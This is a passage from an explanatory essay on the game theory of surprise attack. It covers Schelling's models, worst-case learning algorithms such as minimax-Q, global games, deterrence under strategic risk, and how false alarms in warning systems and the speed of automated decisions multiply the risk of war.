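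A maximin planner is indifferent between the options because the worst result of each is −1, and maximin compares only worst results. Secure retaliation is the main remedy for the fear of surprise attack, but it gives a maximin planner no reason to prefer peace.

Breaking ties by comparing the next-worst results would make the planner hold, but only if the tie is exact. Suppose a country that attacks, whether or not its opponent also attacks, ends up with −0.99 because a few more of its bunkers survive. A planner using the tie-break would then attack, because its worst result would be 0.01 better than if it held. A player who compares averages would still hold unless it was more than 99.5 per cent sure of being attacked. Estimates of damage in a nuclear war are not nearly precise enough to establish a difference of 0.01, so a maximin planner's decision could depend on a rounding error.

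### Learning algorithms that expect an enemy

Nobody has to write "assume the worst" into a machine's military doctrine for it to behave in this way, because some learning algorithms include the assumption in their arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its estimates of how good each action is. A standard method, Q-learning, keeps a table of these estimates. Michael Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), adapted it to games between two opponents whose interests are directly opposed. The resulting algorithm, minimax-Q, stores a value *Q* for each combination of situation *s*, own action *a* and opponent's action *o*. After every move it makes two calculations:

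*Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) + α [*r* + γ*V*(*s′*)]

*V*(*s*) = max over π of min over *o* of Σ π(*a*) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*)

The first line moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward *r* plus the discounted value of the new situation *s′*. The learning rate α sets how far it moves, and γ sets the discount. The second line calculates the value of a situation by finding the mix of actions π that does best if the opponent responds with whatever hurts the program most. Ordinary Q-learning has no opponent in its formula and takes the action with the highest estimate.

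This example uses a single round of Schelling's game with *h* at 0.5. Littman's program begins with every estimate at 1 and chooses at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, α is 1, so each estimate becomes the latest payoff.

1. While both sides hold, the program gets 1 and its estimates do not change.
2. The first time it holds against an attack, its estimate for that combination falls to −0.5. Attacking now looks safer, so it switches to attacking.
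3. It attacks a peaceful opponent and gets 0.5. The formula now recommends attacking three times in four.
4. It attacks an opponent that is also attacking and gets 0. From then on it attacks every time.

The program would end up with the same policy whether its opponents attacked half the time or once in a thousand rounds, though it would learn more slowly if attacks were rare. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) describes a simpler approach, ordinary Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of a noisy environment. Its estimates are averages over everything the opponent has done. Against an opponent that attacks with a steady frequency, such a program learns to attack only if that frequency is above 1 − *h*, which is Schelling's tipping point.

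Once it has learned the payoffs, minimax-Q attacks at the first step even in a longer game that rewards patience. Suppose each peaceful round brings 0.1 and leads to another round, any attack ends the game with Schelling's payoffs, and γ is 0.9. Endless peace is then worth 1 in total. But minimax-Q assumes the opponent will do as much harm as possible, so it values the game from the next round on at 0. A peaceful round now is therefore worth only 0.1 to the program, a tenth of the value of endless peace, and attacking still gives the best worst-case result.

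Littman proposed minimax-Q only for two-player *zero-sum* games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, and not for standoffs. He acknowledges that this leaves out cooperation. In zero-sum games the algorithm's caution is valuable. Littman trained programs to play a simple form of soccer on a grid of 20 squares, then trained a challenger to exploit each one. The two minimax-Q programs won 35 and 37.5 per cent of games against their challengers, while the two Q-learning programs won none. The caution also slowed play against a random player. The minimax-Q and Q-learning programs that had trained against that player each won over 99 per cent of their games against it, but the Q-learning program finished 11,300 games in the time the minimax-Q program took to finish 6,500. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly criticises minimax-Q for keeping to its equilibrium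 strategy even when its opponent has weaknesses to exploit.

### Limiting the imagined opponent

More recent methods are designed to keep the protection without assuming the worst of everyone. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out that an adversary rewarded only for lowering its partner's score will often ruin its own score too. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together, older methods meant to encourage varied playing styles instead produced cooks who blocked the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish. Cooks trained with one of these methods scored 240 with their training partners and 1.25 with others. Cooks trained with the new method scored 240 in both cases.

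Its central restriction is that the adversary must be rational, meaning that its behaviour is the best reply to something its partner might do. This rules out pure sabotage, but the adversary may still attack in Schelling's game, because attacking is the best reply to an attack, even though a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets *h* when it could have had 1. A program trained against this adversary would therefore still learn to strike first. Lauffer and colleagues found something similar in chicken, where the restriction made no difference and the adversary always took the aggressive action. The program facing it learned to yield, which is the safe choice in chicken.

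A stricter limit would solve the problem in Schelling's game. If the program considered only opponents that respond optimally to its actual policy, a policy of holding would lead the opponent to hold, and peace would be worth 1. But the opponent would have to know the policy and believe it, which rules out much of the mistrust that makes the standoff dangerous.

Other robust methods plan for the worst case in the environment instead of in the opponent's behaviour. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) studies strategies that keep their guarantees when the players' model of their environment is wrong. This kind of pessimism can favour peace, because a commander who assumes that his own missiles will fail is less inclined to launch them than one who assumes that the enemy is about to fire. For example, if a side fears that its surprise attack might be worth only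 0.2 instead of 0.5, and has no doubts about the other payoffs, its tipping point rises from 50 to about 62 per cent.

In stag hunt experiments, caution tends to push learning programs toward hunting hare. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), hunting stag together is worth 4 to each player and a hare is always worth 2. The less risk-averse programs learned to hunt stag and earned a joint return of about 60 over a whole run, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. The cautious programs' one advantage was that an erratic partner hardly affected them. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) reports the same tendency in a repeated stag hunt against an unpredictable opponent. A risk-averse program ended up hunting hare, a risk-seeking one kept cooperating, and a standard learning program hunted stag about 63 per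 cent of the time.

These experiments don't test preemption, because the programs gain nothing from surprise and never have to decide whether to strike before an opponent does. The results make it likely that cautious learners would strike early in Schelling's game, and the arithmetic of minimax-Q supports this, but a direct test would need a game with a first-strike advantage.

### The case for assuming the worst

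The best-known defence of worst-case assumptions comes from offensive realism, a school of thought in international relations. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains the argument that a state must act as if others were hostile, however unlikely that is, because it can almost never be confident about their intentions and no higher authority will rescue it if it guesses wrong. Reassuring gestures do not help much, because a peaceful state will be afraid to make risky ones and a hostile state will also make safe ones.

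This is a serious argument when a single mistake could be fatal. A government that wrongly trusts its neighbour may not survive to correct the error, whereas one that wrongly distrusts it has wasted money on weapons. The argument is much weaker for a first strike, because a government that attacks a peaceful neighbour by mistake has started the war it feared and may not survive that error either. One could therefore accept the realists' case for arming and still reject maximin as a rule for deciding when to attack.

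A lack of trustworthy probabilities is not enough to justify maximin either. Minimax regret also uses no probabilities, yet it recommends holding whenever *h* is below 0.5. If being struck first would be a catastrophe, the payoffs can reflect that and lower the tipping point to, say, 5 per cent. A government with that tipping point would be very nervous, but inspections or a hotline could still calm it. Maximin lowers the tipping point to zero, so no evidence short of certainty can help.

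The deeper objection to maximin is that the opponent, unlike a chess player, is not playing a zero-sum game. In Schelling's table, the two sides' payoffs add up to 2 in peace and 0 in every kind of war. An opponent who attacks a peaceful side gives up half the value of peace to do harm. Some governments might do that, and others might attack by accident. P is the probability of such an attack, and maximin treats it as 1 for every opponent.

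Maximin also depends on which disasters the planner considers. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines the "Dark Forest" argument, made famous by a science fiction novel, that a civilisation which detects another should strike it at once. Dam adds the possibility that there are other civilisations nearby that neither has noticed. These might punish an attacker or help a civilisation that held back. In one example, where the detected neighbour is certain to keep attacking, a civilisation that strikes it survives for an average of 2.63 out of three time steps, compared with 1.91 for one that does nothing.

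Even here, striking is sure to be the better bet only if the chance that an unseen party intervenes is at most 44.5 per cent. Above that, the better choice depends on what the unseen party would do. This limit falls to about 4 per cent when the horizon is two hundred steps longer than the first. Dam makes an exception for a civilisation that knows every other course would destroy it. If a maximin planner includes a possible avenger among the scenarios, attacking may become as bad in the worst case as holding.

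Yoder and Haynes also describe the political scientist Andrew Kydd's model, the main reply to the claim that reassurance is impossible. In it, two states meet twice, with lower stakes the first time, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. With the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use, a benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other, −1 from being exploited and 0 if neither cooperates. These are double Schelling's numbers. A hostile state gets 2 from exploiting the other and only 1 from mutual cooperation.

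Suppose two states meet twice, and each puts the chance that the other is benign at 20 per cent, far below the 50 per cent it would need to risk cooperating in a single meeting. The first meeting's stakes are a fraction α of the second's, and benign states cooperate the second time only with a partner that cooperated the first time.

1. By cooperating at first, a benign state can expect 0.2 × (2α + 2) − 0.8 × α, or 0.4 − 0.4α. By refusing, it can expect 0.2α. It should cooperate if α is below two thirds.
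2. By cooperating at first as a disguise, a hostile state can expect 0.2 × (α + 2) − 0.8 × α, or 0.4 − 0.6α. By exploiting the other at once, it can expect 0.4α. It will show its hand if α is above two fifths.

When the first meeting's stakes are between two fifths and two thirds of the second's, benign states cooperate, hostile ones do not, and each side learns which type the other is. If trust is only 10 per cent, the first meeting's stakes have to be between one fifth and one quarter of the second's. Some range always works, but it becomes very narrow when trust is low, and real governments would have to find it without knowing each other's payoffs. Players in Yoder and Haynes's own laboratory version cooperated less often than the model predicts.

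A maximin planner would never begin this exchange. The worst result of cooperating is a small loss and the worst result of refusing is no loss, so it refuses however low the stakes are. Even for states that compare averages, the method requires a first meeting they can lose without serious harm. States can often arrange this in trade or arms reductions, where they can proceed in small steps. It is much harder when they fear a surprise attack that could destroy their forces the first time it happens.

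## When each side has private information

Schelling's two players know each other's chance of attacking unprovoked, so fear either makes both attack or changes nothing. Governments have to guess that chance. In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games whose players know different things. Later economists used his approach to recover the result Schelling had first looked for, in which fear spreads from a few dangerous players to many peaceful ones. In some of their models, each side knows what it would lose by attacking but not what its opponent would lose. In others, both sides face the same stakes but estimate them slightly differently.

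### Private costs

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) has the simplest private-cost model. Translated into Schelling's table, the model subtracts a private cost *t* from a side's payoff whenever that side attacks. The cost might reflect a leader's conscience or domestic politics, and it is negative for a leader who would enjoy a war or profit from one. A surprise attack is then worth *h* − *t* and a simultaneous attack −*t*, so the tipping point moves from 1 − *h* to 1 − *h* + *t*.

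Suppose *h* is 0.5 and each side's *t* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The average side has exactly Schelling's payoffs, but nobody knows whether the opponent is average. The reasoning then goes in rounds:

1. Sides with *t* below −0.5 prefer a successful surprise attack to peace, so they attack whatever they expect. They make up 25 per cent of possible opponents.
2. Everyone can work this out, so everyone faces at least a 25 per cent chance of attack. That is enough to make sides with *t* between −0.5 and −0.25 attack too, which raises the total to 37.5 per cent.
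3. A 37.5 per cent chance moves sides with *t* up to −0.125, and the total reaches about 44 per cent.
4. Each round adds half as much as the one before, and the total settles at 50 per cent.

Fear has doubled the danger, but it raises it no further because sides with *t* above 0.5 would rather be surprised than fight, so they hold even when they are sure of an attack. Their restraint reassures sides with *t* just below 0.5, who then hold too and reassure others in turn.

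If *h* is 0.2, the total starts at 10 per cent and rises to 15, then 17.5, and finally 20. These are the same numbers as for Schelling's nervous men, but here every side calculates correctly. Fear still grows gradually because the same danger is enough to make only some sides attack.

The outcome depends heavily on how peaceful the most peaceful types are. Suppose *t* ranges from −0.51 to 0.49, with *h* still at 0.5. Only 1 per cent of sides would attack regardless, but none would hold if certain of being attacked. Each round then adds another percentage point until everybody attacks. If the range extends to 0.6, about 9 per cent of sides hold whatever happens, and the chance of attack settles at about 9 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, prove for a broader class of cases that an arms race can be certain however rare aggressive types are.

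Rare aggressors are not enough to make attacks spread, however. There must also be types who are almost willing to attack whatever the other side does. If 1 per cent of sides are aggressors and the other 99 per cent have exactly Schelling's payoffs, nobody follows the aggressors, because a 1 per cent danger is far below the tipping point of 50 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about an earlier model by Kydd, in which states are either greedy or seek only security. A smooth distribution of types seems more realistic than two distinct groups, but it also seems hard to measure.

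Their paper also offers a partial answer to Aumann's objection that promises of peace are worthless because every type would make them. Suppose each side can call itself a hawk or a dove before acting. The most peaceful types say "dove", and so do the real aggressors, who hope to catch them unprepared. Fairly tough types, who mainly want to match whatever their opponent does, say "hawk". If both sides say "hawk", they leave each other alone, because a real aggressor would have said "dove". If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both attack. If both say "dove", the peaceful types hold back and risk facing an aggressor, which is worthwhile if aggressors are rare enough. This can cut the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero. But Baliga and Sjöström say the result does not carry over to starting wars when the advantage of moving first is large, which is when reassurance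 would be most useful.

### Different readings of the same stakes

The two sides' private costs can be unrelated. In a *global game*, by contrast, both sides face the same stakes and each observes them with a small error. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, and Morris and Shin (2000) explain it in *Global Games* with an example about two investors. The investors' choice has the same arithmetic as Schelling's table, with the value of investing in place of 1 − *h*.

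Suppose *h* is uncertain and each side's intelligence service estimates it with a typical error of 0.01. Before seeing the estimates, neither side can rule out that *h* is above 1, where attacking is always better, or below 0, where surprise is a handicap and holding is always better.

A side that estimates *h* at 1.01 attacks. A side that estimates it at 0.98 would prefer peace, but will strike first if it sees even a 2 per cent chance of being attacked. It knows that its opponent's estimate could easily be a few hundredths higher than its own, and the chance that it is above 1 is about 8 per cent, so the side at 0.98 attacks too. After this round, every side with an estimate above roughly 0.97 attacks. The next round lowers the threshold to about 0.95, because sides just below 0.97 now have to fear opponents whose estimates are slightly higher than theirs.

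The line keeps falling until it reaches 0.5. A side whose estimate is exactly on the line thinks its opponent's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, and so sees a 50% chance that the opponent will attack. At those odds, attacking is the best reply only if *h* is above 0.5. The same reasoning works upwards from the sides that estimate *h* below 0 and hold whatever the opponent does, and it also stops at 0.5. The only remaining pattern of behaviour is to attack when the estimate is above 0.5 and hold when it is below.

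More accurate estimates do not move the line. Each side becomes surer of *h*, but a side on the line is just as unsure whether its opponent is above or below it. This uncertainty about what the other side will do, which arises because the two have slightly different information, is *strategic risk*. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two options, the players always end up at the *risk-dominant* equilibrium as the errors vanish. In a symmetric game, that is the equilibrium whose action is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either option.

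When estimates are very accurate, both sides hold at *h* = 0.4 and get 1. At *h* = 0.6, both attack and get 0, although each still values peace well above a successful surprise attack and is almost certain that the other does too. Schelling's players would have kept the peace at 0.6 as long as the chance of an unprovoked attack was below 40 per cent. The new limit is the same as the one for minimax regret, although players in a global game reach it by calculating probabilities, which minimax regret does not use.

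If each side may attack unprovoked with probability P, a side at the threshold for attacking faces a chance of attack of one half plus half of P, and the limit on *h* falls to (1 − P) ÷ 2. With P at 0.2, peace fails once *h* is above 0.4, whereas in Schelling's game it would survive up to 0.8.

Morris and Shin point out that players need not reason through the many rounds it takes the line to fall from 1 to 0.5. Someone who treats the other side's choice as a coin toss, having no better estimate, will behave the same way. The assumption of tiny errors is a more serious problem than the number of rounds. Baliga and Sjöström object in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2009) that it leaves each side almost certain of its opponent's payoffs, which governments seldom are. They show that large, independent uncertainty can also produce a single outcome, but the limit then depends on how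 types are distributed and need not be 0.5.

### When aggression deters

In all these examples, a side becomes more inclined to attack as an attack on it becomes more likely. Economists call such choices *strategic complements*. In a game like chicken, the choices are *strategic substitutes*, and a side that expects aggression backs down. The uncertainty that spreads fear in the earlier examples can keep the peace in chicken, because timid players yield in case they face one of the few opponents who would fight no matter what. But the same uncertainty also encourages bolder players to push harder.

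Baliga and Sjöström consider two countries, one with a reputation for greater hostility. With complements, the country with the milder reputation attacks at a lower level of hostility than its rival would, because it has more to fear. With substitutes, that country becomes cautious, and the one with the more hostile reputation gets its way.

To find out which case applies, Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, model two countries that share a disputed territory. Each can leave the border alone or send troops to claim more land. If only one sends troops, the other can concede or fight, and the first country's chance of winning a fight is θ higher because it moved first. If both send troops, they fight and neither has this advantage. Any fight lowers each country's payoff by φ, on a scale where holding the whole territory is worth 1.

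Each country's aggression makes the other more aggressive only when θ is large and φ is small. A large θ makes it worse to wait while the other country moves, but also more tempting to move while the other waits. The first effect is stronger because each additional piece of land is worth less than the one before, so losing one's own land hurts more than gaining the neighbour's helps. For example, if the value of land rises with the square root of the amount held and φ is 0.1, fear makes equal countries more aggressive only if moving first raises the chance of winning from 50 to at least about 79 per cent. If φ is above about 0.21, no advantage from moving first is large enough, and fear makes them less aggressive.

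Between equally matched countries, a more damaging war can also make conflict *more* likely. As φ rises from a low level, each country will concede more to avoid a fight, which makes a challenge more profitable. Further increases make challenges rarer only once φ is high enough that a country would give up everything to avoid fighting. Baliga and Sjöström suggest this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars.

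Fear of surprise attack can persist even when war would be ruinous. In the border model, a country that has left the border alone can always avoid war by conceding. But Baliga and Sjöström note that if a surprise attack led automatically to war, heavy losses from conflict and a large first-mover advantage could together make each side's aggression encourage the other's. Schelling's table has no option to concede, so expecting an attack always strengthens the case for striking.

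### Greed, fear and weapons

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, use global games to study when weapons keep the peace. Two groups decide in each period whether to attack. If neither attacks, the game continues. Any attack ends it, and each group receives a fixed payoff of *F* if it struck first, *W* if both attacked at once, or *S* if it was surprised. *V* is the value of permanent peace, with later periods discounted.

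They separate two motives. The *predatory* motive is what a side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, *F* − *V*. The *preemptive* motive is what it would gain by attacking an opponent who is also attacking, *W* − *S*. If both sides know all the payoffs, only predation matters, and peace is possible whenever *V* is at least *F*. Nobody needs to fear a surprise, because each can predict the other's choice. If each side instead has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace, equally matched sides can sustain peace only when

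*V* − *F* > *W* − *S*

In Schelling's table this becomes 1 − *h* > *h*, which again means *h* must be below 0.5. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' table does not meet the condition, because a player there loses twice as much by wrongly holding as by wrongly attacking.

With full information, more weapons on both sides always help keep the peace. They make every kind of war more destructive, so *F* falls and attacking a peaceful opponent becomes less attractive. Under strategic risk, they may also make being caught unprepared much worse. The invented figures below illustrate this, with peace worth 1 throughout.

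| | Light weapons | Deadlier weapons | Overwhelming weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first (*F*) | 0.4 | 0.3 | −3 |
| Simultaneous attack (*W*) | 0 | −0.2 | −3 |
| Being surprised (*S*) | −0.4 | −1.2 | −3 |
| Loss from wrongly attacking (*V* − *F*) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Loss from wrongly holding (*W* − *S*) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Peace under strategic risk | Possible | Fails | Possible |

The deadlier weapons make war worse for everyone and reduce the reward for aggression, but peace still fails because they hurt the victim of a surprise attack most. Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer this as a reason nuclear weapons may have prevented direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic rifles seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. Their result for very destructive weapons assumes that the advantage of striking at the same time as the enemy, rather than being surprised, shrinks to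 its minimum as arsenals grow. This is true of missiles on submarines, but missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground belong in the middle column, however powerful they are.

Unequal strength has a similar double effect. It tempts the stronger side to attack, so with full information it always makes peace harder to keep. But neither side gains much from preemption, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise and the weaker side will lose badly whether or not it strikes in time. When the sides differ, the test requires the product of their two values of *V* − *F* to be greater than the product of their two values of *W* − *S*.

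Two equal sides with *h* at 0.6 fail this test because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 is less than 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If one side is much stronger, it might get 0.8 by striking first, 0.5 in a simultaneous attack and 0.3 if surprised, while the weaker side gets 0.1, −0.5 and −0.6. Peace is then possible, because 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 is greater than 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Peace would be impossible if the weaker side were so defenceless that the stronger could get more than 1 by attacking. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore warn against policies that simply equalise the strength of two hostile groups, and against leaving one of them unarmed.

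Outside help can work the same way. With full information, a promise that peacekeepers will arrive late in a war makes war more likely, because it shortens the punishment for starting one. Under strategic risk, the promise also limits what the victim of a surprise attack can lose, so it may make war less likely on balance, especially where the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse.

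Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, find missile defences harder to judge, because they protect their owner from retaliation as well as from surprise attack. They tend to undermine peace between countries that care enough about the future. An ally that joins in only if its partner is attacked first does not have this drawback. In Schelling's game with *h* at 0.6, peace becomes possible if each side has such an ally and this raises the victim's payoff from −0.6 to −0.3. The ally must be able to tell who attacked first, which may be difficult when both sides claim self-defence.

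### What the sides must know about each other

Surprisingly little information is private in these models. In the global games, the sides know how large each other's errors tend to be. In Baliga and Sjöström's models, each side knows every payoff except the other's private cost or hostility, and it knows how likely each possible value of that cost or hostility is. Chassang and Padró i Miquel state that in equilibrium both sides know each other's strategies, and that only their perceptions are private. Each side therefore knows the threshold at which the other's estimate would lead it to attack, but not the estimate itself.

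Automated agents could still have reason to fear each other even if they could read each other's code. The models already assume that each side knows the other's decision rule, and peace still fails at an *h* of 0.6. An agent that reads "attack if the estimate is above 0.5" in its opponent's code learns only what it could have worked out. To know whether the opponent will attack, it would also need to see the data on which the opponent will act.

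If the agents pooled their data and both knew that they were using the same estimate, they would again be playing the game with a common table. Peace would then be an equilibrium for any *h* below 1, but so would mutual attack. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, acknowledge the criticism that public information can bring back multiple equilibria in global games. A shared warning system or a joint inspection might therefore do more good than two excellent private ones, because each side would know what the other had seen.

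Inspection could also help if one agent fixed its rule first and could not change it afterwards. Suppose it visibly commits to hold unless its estimate of *h* is above 0.9. With errors of 0.01, an opponent whose own estimate is 0.6 can be practically certain that it will not be attacked, so it holds too. The opponent would still attack at estimates above about 0.88, because the first agent's estimate might then be over 0.9. The first agent accepts a small risk near that threshold in exchange for peace at every value of *h* from 0.5 to about 0.88. This works only if the opponent is sure that the code it inspected is the code that will run, and that nobody can replace it during a crisis.

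## Warning systems, false alarms and machine speed

Halfway through the 1958 paper, Schelling replaced his all-or-nothing game with a second model, in which fear does multiply. He gave each side a warning system that can be wrong. Both sides still calculate and prefer peace, but a frightened side can now make its alarm more sensitive instead of attacking. Its opponent then has more false alarms to fear and may do the same.

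### Setting the alarm

A warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull, so that the country does nothing while an attack arrives, or a seagull for a bomber, so that the country "retaliates" against an opponent that has done nothing. Schelling defined the system's reliability, *R*, as the chance that it will identify a real attack in time to prevent surprise, and *B* as the chance of a false alarm that provokes an attack by mistake. Spending more money can reduce both errors. With a given system, though, reducing one usually means accepting more of the other, because officers who demand less evidence before acting will miss fewer bombers but mistake more seagulls for bombers.

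Suppose a country can choose between two settings, with these invented figures:

| Setting | Attacks missed (1 − *R*) | Chance of a false alarm (*B*) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 1% |
| Sensitive | 10% | 5% |

The better setting depends on *p*, the chance that the opponent attacks. With *h* at 0.5 and an opponent that uses the cautious setting, the comparison runs as follows:

1. The sensitive setting catches another 40 per cent of attacks. Catching one saves 0.5, the difference between being surprised and fighting on even terms, so the benefit is 0.2 × *p*.
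2. It also adds four percentage points of false alarms. A false alarm against a peaceful opponent replaces peace, worth 1, with an accidental attack, worth 0.25 because it achieves surprise only half the time. The cost is 0.04 × 0.75, or 0.03, times 1 − *p*.
3. The two are equal when *p* is about 13 per cent. Above that, the country should choose the sensitive setting.

A danger of 13 per cent is far too low to justify a deliberate attack. The threshold for that is 50 per cent, or 75 per cent if both sides use the cautious setting, because surprise then works only half the time. But a 13 per cent danger is enough to make a calculating country switch to the sensitive setting, which makes it five times as likely to attack by accident. A planner who acts on the highest probability in a range would switch even sooner. If analysts put the danger between 3 and 14 per cent, that planner would choose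 the sensitive setting, although the middle of the range favours the cautious one.

### The multiplier

How far the fear spreads depends on how strongly each side responds to the other's false alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a faulty software update raises the first side's *B* by one percentage point, and that each side raises its own *B* by half of any rise in the other's.

1. The second side adds 0.5 points.
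2. The first side responds by adding another 0.25.
3. The second side adds 0.125, and the rises continue to shrink.

The first side's *B* ends up 1.33 points higher and the second side's 0.67 points higher. If each side responds with nine tenths of the other's rise, the first side's total rise is 5.3 times the initial one, instead of 1.33 times. If each responds with the full amount, every rise causes another of the same size, and there is no stable point.

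In general, the initial rise grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*₁*k*₂), where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two sides' responses. Only their product matters, so a calm side can steady a nervous one. If one side's response is 1.5, a response of 0.5 from the other gives a factor of 4, but a response of 0.7 brings the product above 1 and the rise never settles. The growth is larger if something frightens both sides equally at the start. The danger then doubles when each responds by half, as it did for Schelling's two nervous men, and increases tenfold when each responds by nine tenths.

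Schelling found that the best warning setting becomes much more sensitive as the tipping point approaches. A false alarm loses a side the advantage that holding has over attacking, and that advantage is shrinking. A more alert opponent has the opposite effect, because it is harder to surprise. In the radar example, if the opponent switches to the sensitive setting, the loss from accidentally attacking it rises from 0.75 to 0.95, and the threshold for switching rises from 13 to 16 per cent. Schelling noted that this effect can be strong enough to make a side lower its own *B* in response.

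The arithmetic comes from economics. According to Wilson's history, Schelling trained as a Keynesian modeller in the second half of the 1940s and applied the same methods to surprise attack. In Keynes's theory, a person who receives an extra dollar spends part of it, which becomes income for someone else, who also spends part of it. One new dollar of spending raises total income by two dollars if everyone spends half of what they receive, and by ten if everyone spends nine tenths. Wilson argues that Schelling took the idea of "stability" from models of national income, and that historians have wrongly treated it as inherent in the logic of nuclear deterrence.

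This origin also explains a limitation of the model, which is that each side observes the other's current setting and adjusts to it, much as a shopper adjusts to a price, without predicting how the other will react. Schelling therefore considered a version in which neither side can see the other's setting but each knows what the other's equipment can do. Any stable point of the original model is also an equilibrium of this version, so the result does not depend entirely on the assumption that neither side predicts the other's reaction.

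Automating these adjustments would not change the multiplier, but it would shorten the time people have to interrupt them. Suppose each side matches the other's rises in full and *B* climbs by one percentage point a round, from 5 to 50 per cent in 45 rounds. Officials would have most of a year to notice if each round took a week, but less than a minute if each took a second.

### A bargain that is hard to check

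A sensitive alarm protects its owner and endangers the other side. Suppose each side has a 15 per cent chance of attacking unprovoked, on top of any false alarms. The two radar settings then give these average payoffs:

| | Second side: cautious | Second side: sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **First side: cautious** | 0.708, 0.708 | 0.645, 0.714 |
| **First side: sensitive** | 0.714, 0.645 | 0.652, 0.652 |

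This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides choose the sensitive setting and get a payoff of 0.652 each, although each would get 0.708 if both chose the cautious setting. These payoffs are also the probabilities of peace, because when both sides choose the same setting, each side's expected gain from surprising the other cancels its expected loss from being surprised. Without warning systems, there would be no false alarms and the probability of peace would be 0.72.

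Schelling concluded that two equally dangerous sides would be better off if both gave up their warning systems. Wilson points out that this followed from the model but contradicted what nearly every strategist at RAND believed. The conclusion has exceptions. If a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace, some warning is necessary to deter one. If one side is much more likely to attack unprovoked, the other side may want to keep some warning. Both sides may also need protection against a third country.

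Even a more modest agreement to use cautious settings would be difficult to verify. An inspector can count radar stations, but *R* and *B* depend largely on how long officers will wait to be sure and what risks they will accept in an emergency. A threshold stored in software would also be difficult to verify, because its owner could change it after the inspector leaves. Punishing a violation afterwards would not be much use, because the violation may be discovered only when it starts a war.

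Equipment is easier to check than thresholds, which is another reason for Schelling's suggestion that a country pay for its enemy's alarms. But better equipment doesn't always mean fewer false alarms. Suppose the radar's sensitive setting has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, the cautious setting has a 1 per cent chance, and the danger of attack is 15 per cent. The country would use the cautious setting. If engineers then cut the sensitive setting's false alarms to 5 per cent, the country would switch to it to catch more attacks, and its chance of a false alarm would rise from 1 to 5 per cent.

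### Risk per decision and risk per hour

In Schelling's game of alternating turns, extra turns were dangerous only if each one brought a new risk of an unprovoked attack. Whether a fast automated agent is more dangerous than a slow human one depends on the same condition. If each decision brings a new 0.1 per cent chance of an unprovoked attack, the cumulative chance is about 10 per cent after 100 decisions and 63 per cent after 1,000. It passes one half, the tipping point in Schelling's original table, at the 693rd decision. An agent that makes one decision a day would reach that point in almost two years, and one that makes a decision every second would reach it in less than 12 minutes.

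If the risk is instead 0.1 per cent per hour, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions in an hour is no more dangerous than one that makes a single decision. Faster decisions could even lower the total risk by ending the crisis sooner. A ten-day crisis would carry a 21 per cent chance of an unprovoked attack, compared with 0.1 per cent for one settled in an hour.

Different sources of error build up in different ways:

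| Source of error | What makes the total risk grow | Effect of faster decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging a new piece of evidence | Separate judgements | More risk per hour |
| Taking an action that the opponent may misread | Actions taken | More risk per hour |
| Equipment failure, a coup, birds on the radar | Hours on alert | None, or less if the crisis is shorter |
| A flaw built into the program | Different situations met | The fault may appear sooner |

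Schelling made a similar distinction in a footnote, suggesting that the chance of a false alarm should probably be measured per unit of time and the chance of a missed attack per incoming attack, while the chance of an unprovoked attack might include some of both. The 63 per cent figure also assumes that errors are independent. If a program analyses the same radar image a thousand times and always gets the same result, there is only one chance of error.

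The risk that an opponent will misread an action matters most in cyber operations, which are already constant. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that more attacks can mean more chances of escalation and miscalculation. It also suggests that officials could ask their own AI system how it would respond to a planned move, since the answer might resemble what the adversary's system would advise. But it considers it unwise to delegate much authority to the system, because an adversary could manipulate it.

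### What a second look is worth

Faster decisions can increase not only the number of decisions but also the risk from each one, because there is less time to check a warning. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in a thousand. False alarms would greatly outnumber real attacks, so after a single alarm the chance that an attack is under way would be only 9 per cent.

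If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also gives an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to 99 per cent; if it does not, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. A government with Schelling's tipping point of 50 per cent could ignore a single alarm even without this check. A government with *h* at 0.95 has a tipping point of 5 per cent, so unless it had time to check the second sensor, it would launch on the first alarm and be wrong about ten times in eleven.

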